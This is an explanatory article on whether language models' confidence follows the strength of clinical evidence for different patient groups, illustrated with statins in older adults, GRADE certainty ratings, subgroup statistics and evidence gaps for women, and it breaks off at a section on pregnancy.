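# Does a language model's confidence follow the strength of the scientific evidence across patient groups?

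## What would it mean for a model's confidence to follow the evidence?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer medical questions for patients and summarise research for clinicians. Some treatments have been tested in dozens of large trials and others in only a few small ones. A treatment can also have plenty of evidence for one kind of patient and almost none for another. Machine-learning researchers have long studied whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and medical researchers have long studied how well published work supports a claim. Combining the two subjects raises the question of whether a model sounds less sure when the research is thin, including when it is thin only for the patient at hand.

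### One question about two patients

A doctor wants to know whether to start each of two patients on a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. Neither patient has ever had heart disease. One is 60, has high blood pressure and has about a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. The other is 80 and has diabetes.

Much research applies to the 60-year-old. In *Statin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease in Adults* (2022), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that grades preventive care, recommends the drug for patients like this one. The panel reviewed 22 trials of the benefits. In the pooled results, people on statins had about a third fewer heart attacks (12 trials, 76,498 people) and 8% fewer deaths from any cause (18 trials, 85,816 people).

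For people aged 76 and over, the same panel called the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against starting a statin. The average age of participants was between 52 and 66 in every trial except PROSPER, which enrolled people aged 70 to 82. Among the 3,239 PROSPER participants who had no heart disease at the start, the relative risk of death on the drug was 1.07, with a confidence interval from 0.86 to 1.35, which is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm.

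A large trial has since supplied some of the missing evidence. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) announced in August that STAREE, a trial of 9,971 Australians aged 70 and over, had found 30% fewer major cardiovascular events with atorvastatin than with placebo (6.0% of participants against 8.3%, over about six years). The drug did not significantly improve survival free of dementia and disability, and The Medical Letter's *Statins for Primary Prevention in Older Adults* (2026) reports that it did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. But STAREE excluded people with diabetes or dementia, so the 80-year-old with diabetes could not have joined. Monash University's *Cholesterol-lowering medication reduces heart attack and stroke risk in older people* (2026) also describes the participants as living independently.

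A careful expert would give the two patients different answers, even when prescribing a statin to both. The expert would tell the 60-year-old that the benefit is well established in people of that age and risk. The expert would tell the 80-year-old that a statin probably helps, because it helped healthier people in their seventies and because its relative benefit in younger adults did not seem to depend on whether they had diabetes. The expert would add that this is an inference from other patients, and that the large new trial left out people with diabetes. A model must include these caveats too if its confidence is to follow the evidence.

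### The terms

Expressed confidence is the certainty stated in a model's answer, whether as a number ("80% sure"), a grade ("low certainty") or through wording ("may", "clearly"). Internal confidence is the certainty inferred from how the model generates its answers. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate. Researchers can estimate internal confidence from those probabilities, or by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. Expressed and internal confidence can differ. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements, or the reverse.

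Calibration is the match between confidence and the share of answers that are correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual formula. Let c be the reported confidence, and let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model is calibrated if

Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every level p that it reports. Of all the answers given at 80%, in other words, 80% should be right.

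Evidence strength, s, is the quantity and quality of published research supporting a claim, whether or not the claim is true. Medicine's standard scale for it is GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. A model shows evidence tracking when its average confidence is higher on questions with a higher s. This definition doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct (Y), so a model can have either evidence tracking or calibration without the other.

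*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) separates direct uncertainty, which is about a fact or number, from indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the underlying knowledge. If someone has flipped a coin and covered it, the one-half probability of heads expresses direct uncertainty. If the coin's owner may be a trickster, there is also indirect uncertainty about whether to trust that probability, which van der Bles and colleagues think is not easily reduced to a number. In the statin case, the confidence interval around the pooled reduction in heart attacks expresses direct uncertainty. The absence of people with diabetes from STAREE is a source of indirect uncertainty, which no confidence interval computed from STAREE's data can include. A model that answers "75% sure" combines both kinds of uncertainty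 in one number.

Strong evidence can also show that a treatment doesn't work, and a model should then be confident in saying so. Its confidence in its answer has to follow the strength of the evidence, whether or not that answer favors the treatment.

### Support is not truth

Before STAREE, there was only weak evidence that statins prevent heart attacks and strokes in healthy older people. The claim turned out to be largely right, at least for people like those in the trial, whose average age was just under 75. The drug's effect on them was presumably the same in 2022 as in 2026, and only the literature had changed. Suppose a model had given the claim 95% confidence in 2022. That answer would have scored well on a calibration test that used the later result as its answer key, but it would have misled readers about the state of the research at the time.

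The opposite error also occurs. Doctors commonly prescribed the antidepressants sertraline and mirtazapine to older adults with depression, and guidelines recommended mirtazapine as a first choice regardless of age. But in the HTA-SADD trial, reported in 2011, neither drug did better than placebo in 326 people who had both depression and Alzheimer's disease. A later Cochrane review, *Antidepressants for treating depression in dementia*, found high-quality evidence of little or no effect on depression scores, though moderate-quality evidence on remission did favour the drugs.

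Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, count this among 396 "medical reversals", established practices that a randomised trial found to be no better than earlier practice or doing less. They found the 396 in 3,017 trial reports, or about one reversal for every eight reports. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, cites such reversals as a reason to distinguish the strength of evidence from truth.

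The 396 reversals need careful interpretation because established practices are not always well supported by evidence. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots, although hardly anyone had tested them in people who had just had a stroke. When researchers tested them in about 2,500 of these patients, clots formed in 10% of those with stockings and 10.5% of those without. Some of the reversals therefore overturned practices that had only thin evidence behind them.

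With the antidepressants, the stockings and the statins, doctors extended a treatment to patients whom the earlier research had barely covered. The inference that it would work held for statins in healthy older people and failed for the other two. Nobody could have known beforehand which inferences would hold. Knowing the strength of the evidence is useful in practice because it lets people recognize a claim as an inference before later research settles whether it is right.

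### A model that is calibrated and tracks nothing

An invented example shows how much calibration and evidence tracking can differ. A tester asks a model 100 medical questions. Fifty have strong evidence behind them, and the model answers 45 of those (90%) correctly. The other fifty have weak evidence, and the model answers 30 (60%) correctly, for a total of 75 correct answers.

If the model attaches "75% sure" to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated by the formula above, because 75% of its answers are right. But its confidence doesn't indicate which half a question came from. It is 15 points too low on the strong half and 15 points too high on the weak half, and the two errors cancel in the total. The table compares this model with two others that give the same 100 answers.

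| Stated confidence, strong half | Stated confidence, weak half | Calibrated over all 100? | Tracks the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 60% | Yes, and within each half | Yes |
| 99% | 80% | No, too sure in both halves | Yes, in direction |

The model in the bottom row is overconfident everywhere, but a reader could still use its confidence to tell which answers rest on more research. The reader couldn't do that with the model in the top row, even though it would pass a calibration test.

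The cancelling does more damage when the two sets of questions are unequal in size. If only 10 of the 100 questions had weak evidence, the model would get 87 right, and a flat "87% sure" would again be perfectly calibrated overall. But the model would be 27 points too sure on the ten questions with weak evidence. If those ten were the questions about pregnant women, or about people over 80 with diabetes, all of the overconfidence would fall on those patients, and the overall score would not show it.

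Forecasting researchers have known about the problem for decades. They separate reliability, which is calibration, from resolution, which is how well the forecasts sort likely events from unlikely ones. Real models show the gap. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, internal confidence and the agreement of repeated answers. Their calibration errors were statistically indistinguishable, all around 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agreement of repeated answers had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. (The calibration figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so the comparison is rougher than it looks.)

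*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a model that, like the one above, is wrong 25% of the time. Its confidence is well calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as the average in published studies. That separation is poor enough that lowering the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also discards 52% of the correct ones.

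In the invented example, accuracy is lower where the evidence is weak, so a model whose confidence matched its accuracy in each half would also track the evidence. Accuracy can also stay high where the evidence is weak. Suppose the answer key for the weak half follows current guidelines, and the model has memorised them. It might then score 90% on both halves. Calibration would require 90% confidence on both, even though tracking the evidence would require lower confidence on the weak half.

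When the evidence on a question is weak, the correct answer may be "the evidence is insufficient", and a model can be both correct and entirely sure when it gives that answer. A tester therefore has to specify which claim the confidence applies to. For the 80-year-old with diabetes, a model should be much more confident that "trials have not settled whether a statin will lower this patient's risk" than that "a statin will lower this patient's risk".

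### Three things called evidence

Studies of medical AI use the word "evidence" in at least three senses, and results about one may not apply to the others.

"Evidence" often means the facts of the patient's case, such as symptoms, scans and blood tests. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) propose that raters score whether a model's confidence is proportionate to the available evidence. Their example of a properly named uncertainty is a diagnosis that can't be excluded without a chest X-ray. More tests on the patient would resolve that doubt, but not a doubt about whether a treatment works in people like the patient. Jiang and colleagues also point out that appropriate confidence in a single case does not establish calibration, which requires predictions and outcomes across many cases.

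Evidence can also mean the studies placed in the prompt, as when a doctor pastes in the abstract of STAREE or a search tool fetches it. The model can then detect a small sample or a missing control group, but it may still lack information about whether ten other trials found the opposite.

The third meaning, and the main subject here, is the published literature as a whole. Tayebi Arasteh contrasts a recommendation backed by several large randomised trials with one that rests on a single small study or on expert opinion. Unless it searches, a model has to judge the difference from what it learned in training.

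The meanings interact, so learning more about a patient can be a good reason for a model to become less sure. For example, the details "aged 80, with diabetes" are complete and certain facts about the case, but they move the question from a well-studied area of the literature to a poorly studied one.

### Why readers need the signal

People who aren't told the quality of evidence seem to assume that it is good. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*, ran two online experiments with 2,140 American adults, who saw a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. The graphic labelled the evidence as high quality, labelled it as low quality, or carried no label. People who saw no label responded much like those told that the quality was high. People told that it was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less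 effective. The effects were small, and the experiments tested a graphic rather than a conversation with a chatbot. But Tayebi Arasteh raises the same concern about language models, arguing that when a model's answer presents a tentative finding as firmly as a settled one, the reader gets no sign of how much research lies behind it.

A model's wording can show readers how confident it is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested people's trust in answers from three older models. The models' internal confidence was generally a more accurate guide to whether an answer was right than people's judgments were. When the researchers matched the wording of the explanations to that internal confidence, the gap narrowed for all three models.

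But telling people that the evidence is weak can discourage them from following advice that would help them. In one of the two experiments by Schneider and colleagues, people who saw the "low" label also said they were less likely to wear eye protection. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, a later pair of online trials in Norway and the United States, found that stating the uncertainty made people less inclined to follow the advice. Some of the healthy 78-year-olds who heard in 2022 that the evidence on statins was insufficient may have turned down a drug that would have prevented a heart attack.

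## How is the strength of evidence graded for a question and a population?

When the USPSTF called the evidence on statins after 75 insufficient, it was following a written procedure, and medicine has several of these. GRADE, the standard one, is short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. More than 100 organisations have adopted it, according to *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews* (2019), among them the World Health Organization and Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews. (Climate scientists and the agencies that classify cancer hazards have scales of their own.)

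### From study design to a grade

Raters apply GRADE to one outcome of one question at a time. The question names a population, a treatment and an alternative. The same drug can therefore have high-certainty evidence about its effect on strokes and low-certainty evidence about its effect on deaths.

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, whereas evidence from observational studies, in which patients or doctors choose the treatment, starts at low. This is because people who take a drug differ from people who don't in ways that statistical adjustment never fully removes. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025), part of a restatement of the method in the BMJ, describes an exception. Records of 97,000 colonoscopies provide high-certainty evidence on perforations (0.85 per 1,000) without a comparison group, because people who don't have a colonoscopy can't have their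 bowel perforated by one.

Raters then look for five reasons to lower the level, usually by one step each and sometimes by two. One is risk of bias, which means flaws in how the studies were run. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the six weaker trials found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while the three sound trials found a reduction of 1.0 day. The reviewers used only the sound trials and kept the grade, but raters lower it when flawed trials supply most of the evidence. Another reason is publication bias, which occurs when a study's results affect whether or how it is published. Of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive.

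Inconsistency is unexplained disagreement between studies. Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, illustrate it with two invented sets of four trials. In the first set, the risk falls by 24% to 29% in every trial. In the second, it falls by more than half in two trials and rises by about a fifth in the other two. The pooled results are nearly identical (relative risks of 0.73 and 0.74), but only the first set deserves much trust.

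Imprecision means that the confidence interval is too wide to settle the question. Corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that whether to lower the grade depends on a value judgment. If the smallest benefit that matters to patients is 10 deaths prevented per 1,000, the interval includes effects too small to matter, and raters lower the grade. If it is 5, they don't, so two careful panels could grade the same trials differently.

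The fifth reason, indirectness, is a mismatch between the people, treatments or outcomes in the studies and those in the question. It matters most for patient groups, and GRADE's guidance on it is more permissive than you might expect.

The Cochrane handbook chapter *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) also gives three reasons to raise the level of observational evidence. The first is a large effect. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can add one level, and one above 5 or below 0.2 can add two. Babies who sleep on their fronts have about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough for one level. The second is a dose-response pattern, although this can mislead. Pancreatic cancer once seemed to become more common with each extra cup of coffee, because heavier smokers drank more coffee.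 The third applies when the likely biases would have hidden the effect, as when sicker patients received the drug and still did better. The 2025 restatement keeps only the first two reasons.

### The standard wording

GRADE has its own wording for each of its four levels. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2020) developed the current wording through workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in reviews or guidelines (*GRADE guidelines 26*).

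| Certainty | If the treatment seems to help | If it seems to change little |
|---|---|---|
| High | "reduces" | "results in little to no difference" |
| Moderate | "probably reduces" | "probably results in little to no difference" |
| Low | "may reduce" | "may result in little to no difference" |
| Very low | "the evidence is very uncertain" | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

Separate words such as "slightly" describe the size of the effect. The hedges are conventions, and not everyone understands them as intended. Some respondents complained that "may" could mean "may or may not", and about half rejected "likely" as a description of low-certainty evidence.

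Schünemann and colleagues reproduce an example in which the wording of the conclusion depends on the patient's age. Antibiotics often give children diarrhoea, and probiotics might prevent it. In children under 5 (seven trials, 1,474 children), the relative risk with probiotics was 0.41, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.55. The evidence was rated down one level because many children dropped out of the trials, so the conclusion was that probiotics "probably" decrease diarrhoea. In children over 5 (four trials, 624 children), the relative risk was 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. The evidence was rated down a second level because this estimate was imprecise, and "probably" became "may". A model whose confidence tracked the evidence would be less confident that probiotics help an 8-year-old than a 3-year-old.

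Many medical claims lack the high-certainty evidence needed to state them without a qualifier such as "probably" or "may". *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* (Pacheco, Rêgo and colleagues, 2026) examined 102 systematic reviews and found no high-certainty evidence for any condition. For 16 of the 39 conditions, the reviews had not used GRADE to rate effectiveness.

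### The Task Force's letters

The USPSTF grades recommendations, so its letters combine the size of a service's net benefit (benefits minus harms) with how certain the panel is about it. An A means high certainty that the net benefit is substantial. A B means either high certainty that it is moderate or moderate certainty that it is moderate to substantial. A C means at least moderate certainty that it is small, and the panel advises doctors to offer the service selectively. A D means at least moderate certainty that the service has no net benefit or does more harm than good, and the panel advises against it. An I, for insufficient, means the panel can't weigh benefits against harms because evidence is missing, poor or conflicting.

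Statins get three of these letters. Adults aged 40 to 75 with a risk factor such as high blood pressure get a B if their ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is at least 10%, and a C if it is between 7.5% and 10%. The grades differ because the same proportional cut in risk gives a larger absolute benefit when the starting risk is higher. In an example from Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, a treatment that always cuts risk by a third lowers a 30% risk by 10 percentage points and a 3% risk by only 1 point. People aged 76 and over get an I because too few trials have been done at that age.

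A D grade can rest on trials as strong as those behind an A grade, and only an I grade marks weak evidence. We should therefore not expect a model's confidence to decline steadily from A to D.

### No studies, inconclusive studies and no difference

"There is no evidence that it works" can describe three situations. The first is that nobody has studied the question. The second is that researchers have studied it without settling it. For example, a review of lower steroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, estimated 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues would lower the rating of that evidence by two levels because the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. The third is that good trials have shown that the treatment makes little difference, as with antidepressants and depression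 scores in people with dementia.

The width of the confidence interval distinguishes the last two. To have high certainty of "little to no difference", raters need an interval that excludes any benefit or harm large enough to matter. A statistically nonsignificant result is not enough on its own. Santesso and colleagues note that authors often misuse the phrases "no evidence of effect" and "evidence of no effect".

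*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) notes that guideline panels sometimes say there is no evidence for a treatment in children when they mean there are no trials in children. Trials in adults may still support low or even moderate certainty about the treatment's effects in children.

### What a small subgroup does to precision

A trial can enrol a patient group and still provide little evidence about it. The width of a confidence interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants. If women make up a quarter of a trial, the interval for women is √4 = 2 times as wide as the interval for everyone, provided that outcomes are equally common and equally variable in both sexes. The interval for the difference between women and men is wider still, because it includes the uncertainty of both estimates. For a subgroup that makes up a share p of the participants,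 the interval for the difference between its estimate and that of the remaining participants is √(1/p + 1/(1 − p)) times as wide as the interval for the whole trial.

| Subgroup's share of participants | Width of its own interval (whole trial = 1) | Width of the interval for the difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 4.6 |

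In a hypothetical trial, the relative risk is 0.75 in both men and women, with an overall interval of 0.62 to 0.91. Men make up three-quarters of the participants, and their interval is 0.60 to 0.94. The interval for women is wider, from 0.51 to 1.11, and includes 1, which means no effect. The data provide no evidence that the drug works differently in men and women, so it would be careless to report that it works only in men. To measure a difference between the sexes as precisely as the overall effect, the trial would have needed more than five times as many participants.

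### When to believe a subgroup effect

The right way to test whether two groups differ is to compare their results directly, with a test of interaction. In the probiotics example, the gap between relative risks of 0.81 and 0.41 is 0.68 on a logarithmic scale. The published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.21 and 0.16, which combine to 0.27 (the square root of the sum of their squares). The gap is about 2.6 times this combined standard error, so a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if probiotics worked equally well at both ages.

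But a low p-value isn't enough to establish a subgroup effect. Guyatt and colleagues put the burden of proof on whoever claims one, because most such claims turn out to be spurious. They ask whether the researchers named the subgroup in advance, predicted the direction of the difference, and tested only a few such ideas (ideally three or fewer). They also give much more weight to comparisons within trials than between them, since separate trials differ in many ways besides the trait of interest. The probiotics result looks weaker on that point if the younger and older children were in different trials, as the counts suggest. *GRADE guidelines: 7* adds a biological rationale to the criteria.

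One of their examples comes from trials of beta blockers in heart failure. Deaths fell by 18% for every five beats per minute that the drugs lowered patients' heart rates, with a p-value of 0.006 for interaction. But the researchers had tested 12 hypotheses, and 12 independent tests have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison was also entirely between trials. The claim was rated moderately credible using ICEMAN, a formal checklist for such claims.

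Raters grade the evidence for each group separately if a subgroup effect is credible, and otherwise give one grade for everybody. Most patient groups therefore have no grade of their own, and anyone who wants to know how strong the evidence is for, say, women over 80 will usually have to assess it themselves.

### What confidence is warranted in a group nobody has studied?

GRADE usually advises against lowering the grade when trial participants differ from the target patients in age, ethnicity or coexisting disease. Guyatt and colleagues argue that this is because relative effects seldom depend on such traits. They also acknowledge that if nearly all the evidence comes from younger people, nobody can test whether older people respond differently. Raters must then reason from biology or from similar conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure".

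So the two systems can disagree about the 80-year-old with diabetes. In 2022, raters using GRADE could defensibly have kept the grade from younger patients, while the Task Force gave an I, for insufficient evidence. A model that sounded equally sure about the 80-year-old and a younger patient would have matched that GRADE rating but not the Task Force's.

There is a strong case for using evidence from other patient groups when direct evidence is poor. Kidney patients on dialysis who need a new heart valve can have a mechanical one, which requires lifelong anticoagulants, or one made from animal tissue, which doesn't. Direct comparisons gave only very low certainty about some of the bleeding, so the reviewers turned to five randomised trials of the anticoagulant warfarin in other patients. Bleeding was three times as common on warfarin as on placebo. Even after lowering their rating because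 this evidence was indirect, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves cause more bleeding. Evidence of harm often applies across patient groups because a drug's side effects tend to be similar whatever the illness.

Statisticians can put numbers on borrowing with partial pooling, which treats each group's true effect as one draw from a spread of effects across groups. Take the relative risk of 0.75 from the invented trial, whose standard error on the logarithmic scale is 0.10, and let τ be the standard deviation of true effects between groups. The standard error for a group that nobody has studied is then

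√(τ² + 0.10²)

If τ is 0.1, most groups' relative risks lie within about 20% of the average, and the interval for the unstudied group runs from 0.57 to 0.99, so the drug probably helps them too. If τ is 0.3, the interval runs from 0.40 to 1.39, so the drug could greatly reduce their risk or increase it. Suppose a small trial in that group then finds a relative risk of 0.95, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.41. On its own, this result suggests that the drug has little or no effect. With τ at 0.1, partial pooling gives the evidence from other patients two-thirds of the weight, and the combined estimate is 0.81, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.02.

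The dispute over borrowing is largely about the size of τ, which can't be estimated for an unstudied group from its own data. GRADE's advice amounts to assuming that τ is small, and this assumption is well supported for the kinds of people whom trials enrol. But researchers often exclude pregnant women, frail people or those with failing kidneys precisely because they expect the drug to act differently in them, so that support may not extend to the groups with the least evidence.

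Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance sets the group apart, which is often false in pregnancy. The body clears the epilepsy drug lamotrigine much faster during pregnancy, so a dose that controlled a woman's seizures before she conceived may become too low. Averaging over other adults would give the wrong dose and make the estimate look more precise than it is. Borrowed evidence can also become outdated. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from COVID-19. After the omicron variant spread, laboratory tests showed that the antibodies bound to it poorly, and without waiting for new trials, a World Health Organization panel strongly recommended against using them.

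A reasonable rule is to start with the confidence justified by evidence from the patients studied, then lower it for each specific reason to expect a different result in the new group. For a somewhat older patient, a claim about a treatment's benefit may weaken from "reduces" to "probably reduces". Evidence about a dose in pregnancy may drop to "very uncertain".

### How well raters agree

Reviewers can disagree on any of these judgments. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had pairs of experienced reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the overall grade, kappa was 0.44 in a review of treatments for bronchiolitis, a lung infection in infants, and 0.18 in one on pain relief for hip fractures. Kappa couldn't be calculated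 for the third review, where the raters agreed 58% of the time. Agreement on precision was persistently low, with kappas of about 0.2. Some raters also wanted to reserve "very low" for questions with no evidence at all, which would make the bottom grade mean different things in different reviews.

The study is old and involved only four raters, and GRADE's guidance has since become more detailed. A 2026 umbrella review, *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, reports an average kappa of 0.75, with values from 0.5 to 1.0 for different pairs of reviewers. Published grades still vary so much that two people regraded everything for *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture* (2026) instead of using the grades in the reviews it covered. Neither figure shows how well raters agree about patient groups. Hartling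 and colleagues left population differences out of their directness ratings because the available guidance conflicted on whether to count these differences.

Disagreement between raters limits how well any model can appear to track the evidence. Random error in the grades weakens their correlation with any other measure, and the highest correlation one can expect to observe is the square root of the grades' reliability. If kappa roughly approximates reliability, a model that followed the true strength of evidence perfectly would show a correlation of at most about 0.87 with grades as reliable as those of 2026, and at most about 0.66 with those from the bronchiolitis review.

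## Which patients and conditions have little evidence behind their care?

### How rare high-certainty evidence is

Few claims earn the top evidence grade in any large count, though raters may disagree about individual grades. *Most healthcare interventions … are not effective according to high quality evidence* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) examined a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and early 2021. The sample contained 1,567 interventions, including drugs, operations and therapies, that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The evidence on the main outcome was of high certainty for 158 of them (10.1%). Only 87 (5.6%) had high-certainty evidence of a statistically significant benefit on that outcome and were judged effective by the reviewers.

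For most of the other 94% of interventions, the research was too weak to be sure whether they worked, so the title doesn't mean that they failed. The highest evidence grade for any outcome was moderate for 30% of the interventions, low for 34% and very low for 24%. The reviewers quantified harms for only 37%, so a treatment can have good evidence of benefit but hardly any about its side effects.

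*Certainty of evidence in Cochrane systematic reviews over 15 years* (Starck and Boutron, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract 59,979 certainty grades from 6,346 reviews. In its preliminary results, 7% of the grades were high, 24% moderate, 37% low and 33% very low, with no improvement since 2010. *Study results from journals with a higher impact factor are closer to "truth"* found high certainty for 26 of 986 meta-analyses (2.6%). The shares differ partly because Howick and colleagues looked at one main outcome per intervention, whereas the 986 meta-analyses came from 59 reviews, about 17 each, and many presumably concerned minor outcomes that few trials had measured.

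Guideline panels also have to answer questions for which they find no usable studies. Of 585 recommendations that the Danish Health Authority issued between 2014 and 2021, 36% rested on expert consensus, according to *Usefulness of Cochrane Reviews in Clinical Guideline Development*.

### More research is not always better evidence

Researchers publish about 35,000 new clinical trials a year, according to Boutron's *Overcoming Challenges to Ensure the Truthworthiness and Impact of Evidence Synthesis* (2025). Heart disease is among the most heavily studied subjects, yet in the sample of Howick and colleagues, only 2 of the 44 interventions from Cochrane's heart group had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome. The figures were 6 of 22 for infectious diseases and 5 of 11 for breast cancer. These numbers are too small to rank the fields, and reviewers may prefer unsettled questions. But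 they are consistent with the case of cannabis, which has been reviewed many times with no high-certainty findings.

Extra studies reduce random error, but they don't remove a bias that the studies share. Suppose a vitamin has no effect on heart attacks, but the people who take it are already healthier, so observational studies converge on a relative risk of 0.80. A modest set of studies might give a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.03. With ten times as many participants, the interval shrinks to between 0.74 and 0.87. The larger literature looks far more convincing, but its interval excludes the true value of 1. Under GRADE, both sets of observational studies would start at low certainty.

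Observational studies also suggested that high-dose folic acid prevented pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure. An international trial in women at risk of it then found that folic acid did not prevent it, as Moayad, Mihan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Inclusion of women who are pregnant, lactating, or of reproductive potential in clinical trials*.

The number of papers on a topic may be becoming an even poorer guide to the strength of its evidence. The GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes work by Spick and colleagues on papers that draw on 36 large health datasets. It suggests that formulaic, low-quality papers are multiplying, perhaps with the help of AI. A tester who labelled topics by number of papers would measure popularity as much as evidence strength.

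### How many clinical questions can the literature answer?

*Introducing Answered with Evidence* (Baldwin, Dinh and colleagues, 2025) used 2,942 questions that doctors and researchers had sent between 2022 and 2025 to Atropos Health, a company that produces studies from patient records on request. The team put all of them to System, a tool that searches the biomedical literature and writes an answer with a language model. They put a random sample of 1,739 to Perplexity, a similar tool, restricted to academic publications. They also tried Alexandria, Atropos's own library of observational studies.

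A single language model judged whether the retrieved material was related to the question, whether it answered the question directly, and whether the written answer kept to that material. Answers that passed all three checks received a green badge. System received one on 44.6% of questions and Perplexity on 21.3%.

Among the questions that both literature tools tried, at least one tool earned green on 54.7%, and neither did on the remaining 45.3%. The paper concludes that published sources alone leave about 55% of questions inadequately answered, but that figure is the share on which System failed.

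Even 45% is a doubtful estimate of how often the literature lacks evidence. Under the paper's scheme, a yellow badge marks a true evidence gap, where the tool found related research and reported it faithfully but no study addressed the question. A red badge means that the material was irrelevant or that the answer went beyond it. System received yellow badges on 2.8% of questions and Perplexity on 27.5%. If yellow badges measured gaps in published research, two tools that search much the same literature shouldn't differ tenfold. Both tools received red badges on more than half of their questions. Some of those searches may have failed because no relevant research exists, but others probably missed it. Doctors also have more reason to use a service like this when they haven't found an answer elsewhere, which would make the sampled questions harder than those in everyday practice.

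In another respect, the green badges overstate the evidence. The judge didn't rate the quality of the studies, so one small observational study could get a green badge as easily as ten large trials.

All five authors work for Atropos, which owns Alexandria and has an interest in showing that published research falls short. Alexandria did best, earning green on 50.1% of questions, and at least one of Alexandria and System earned green on 70.2%. Atropos built Alexandria from studies it had made for earlier inquiries, so Alexandria may already have held studies made for some of the test questions.

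### Women: missing participants and missing results

A patient group can lack evidence because few of its members joined the trials (under-enrolment) or because the trial reports gave no separate results for the group (under-reporting). Researchers can often fix under-reporting with data they already hold, but only new trials can fix under-enrolment.

Women are underrepresented in heart disease trials. Bley, Mathez and colleagues (2025), in *Consideration of sex/gender aspects in cardiovascular clinical trials*, examined 1,593 trials published from 2018 to 2024. Women made up 38.5% of the 1.86 million participants. Because some heart diseases are more common in men, the researchers also compared women's share of trial participants with their share of patients with each disease. A ratio of 1 means proportional enrolment. The median was 0.77 for all trials and 0.57 for trials of ischaemic heart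 disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the heart's blood supply.

The reporting was worse than the enrolment. Bley and colleagues checked 632 of the trials and found that 98.8% listed the participants' sex in a table, but only 39.9% considered sex when analysing the outcomes, even counting those that only adjusted for it. Of the trials that mentioned side effects, 2.6% broke them down by sex. The researchers excluded follow-up papers, which contain some of these results. Surgical research has the same problem. *Sex-Based Representation and Outcome Reporting in Thoracolumbar Burst Fracture Research* covers 491 reports on one type of spinal fracture. The number of women was given in 93.9% of the reports, but only 10.6% gave any result related to sex.

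Better reporting would still leave the results for women imprecise. *A comprehensive analysis of female participation in cardiovascular trials* covers 115 trials in which women averaged 29.1% of participants. A trial's precision depends mainly on how many participants have the event being studied, such as a heart attack. In 33 of 46 trials, women's share of those events was smaller than their share of participants. It averaged 26.2%, which makes the confidence interval for women roughly twice as wide as the one for all participants.

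Treatments for conditions that only women have can also lack strong evidence. Howick and colleagues' sample included 62 interventions from Cochrane's gynaecology and fertility group, and none had high-certainty evidence on the main outcome. At the overall rate of 10%, we would expect about six.

### Pregnancy and breastfeeding

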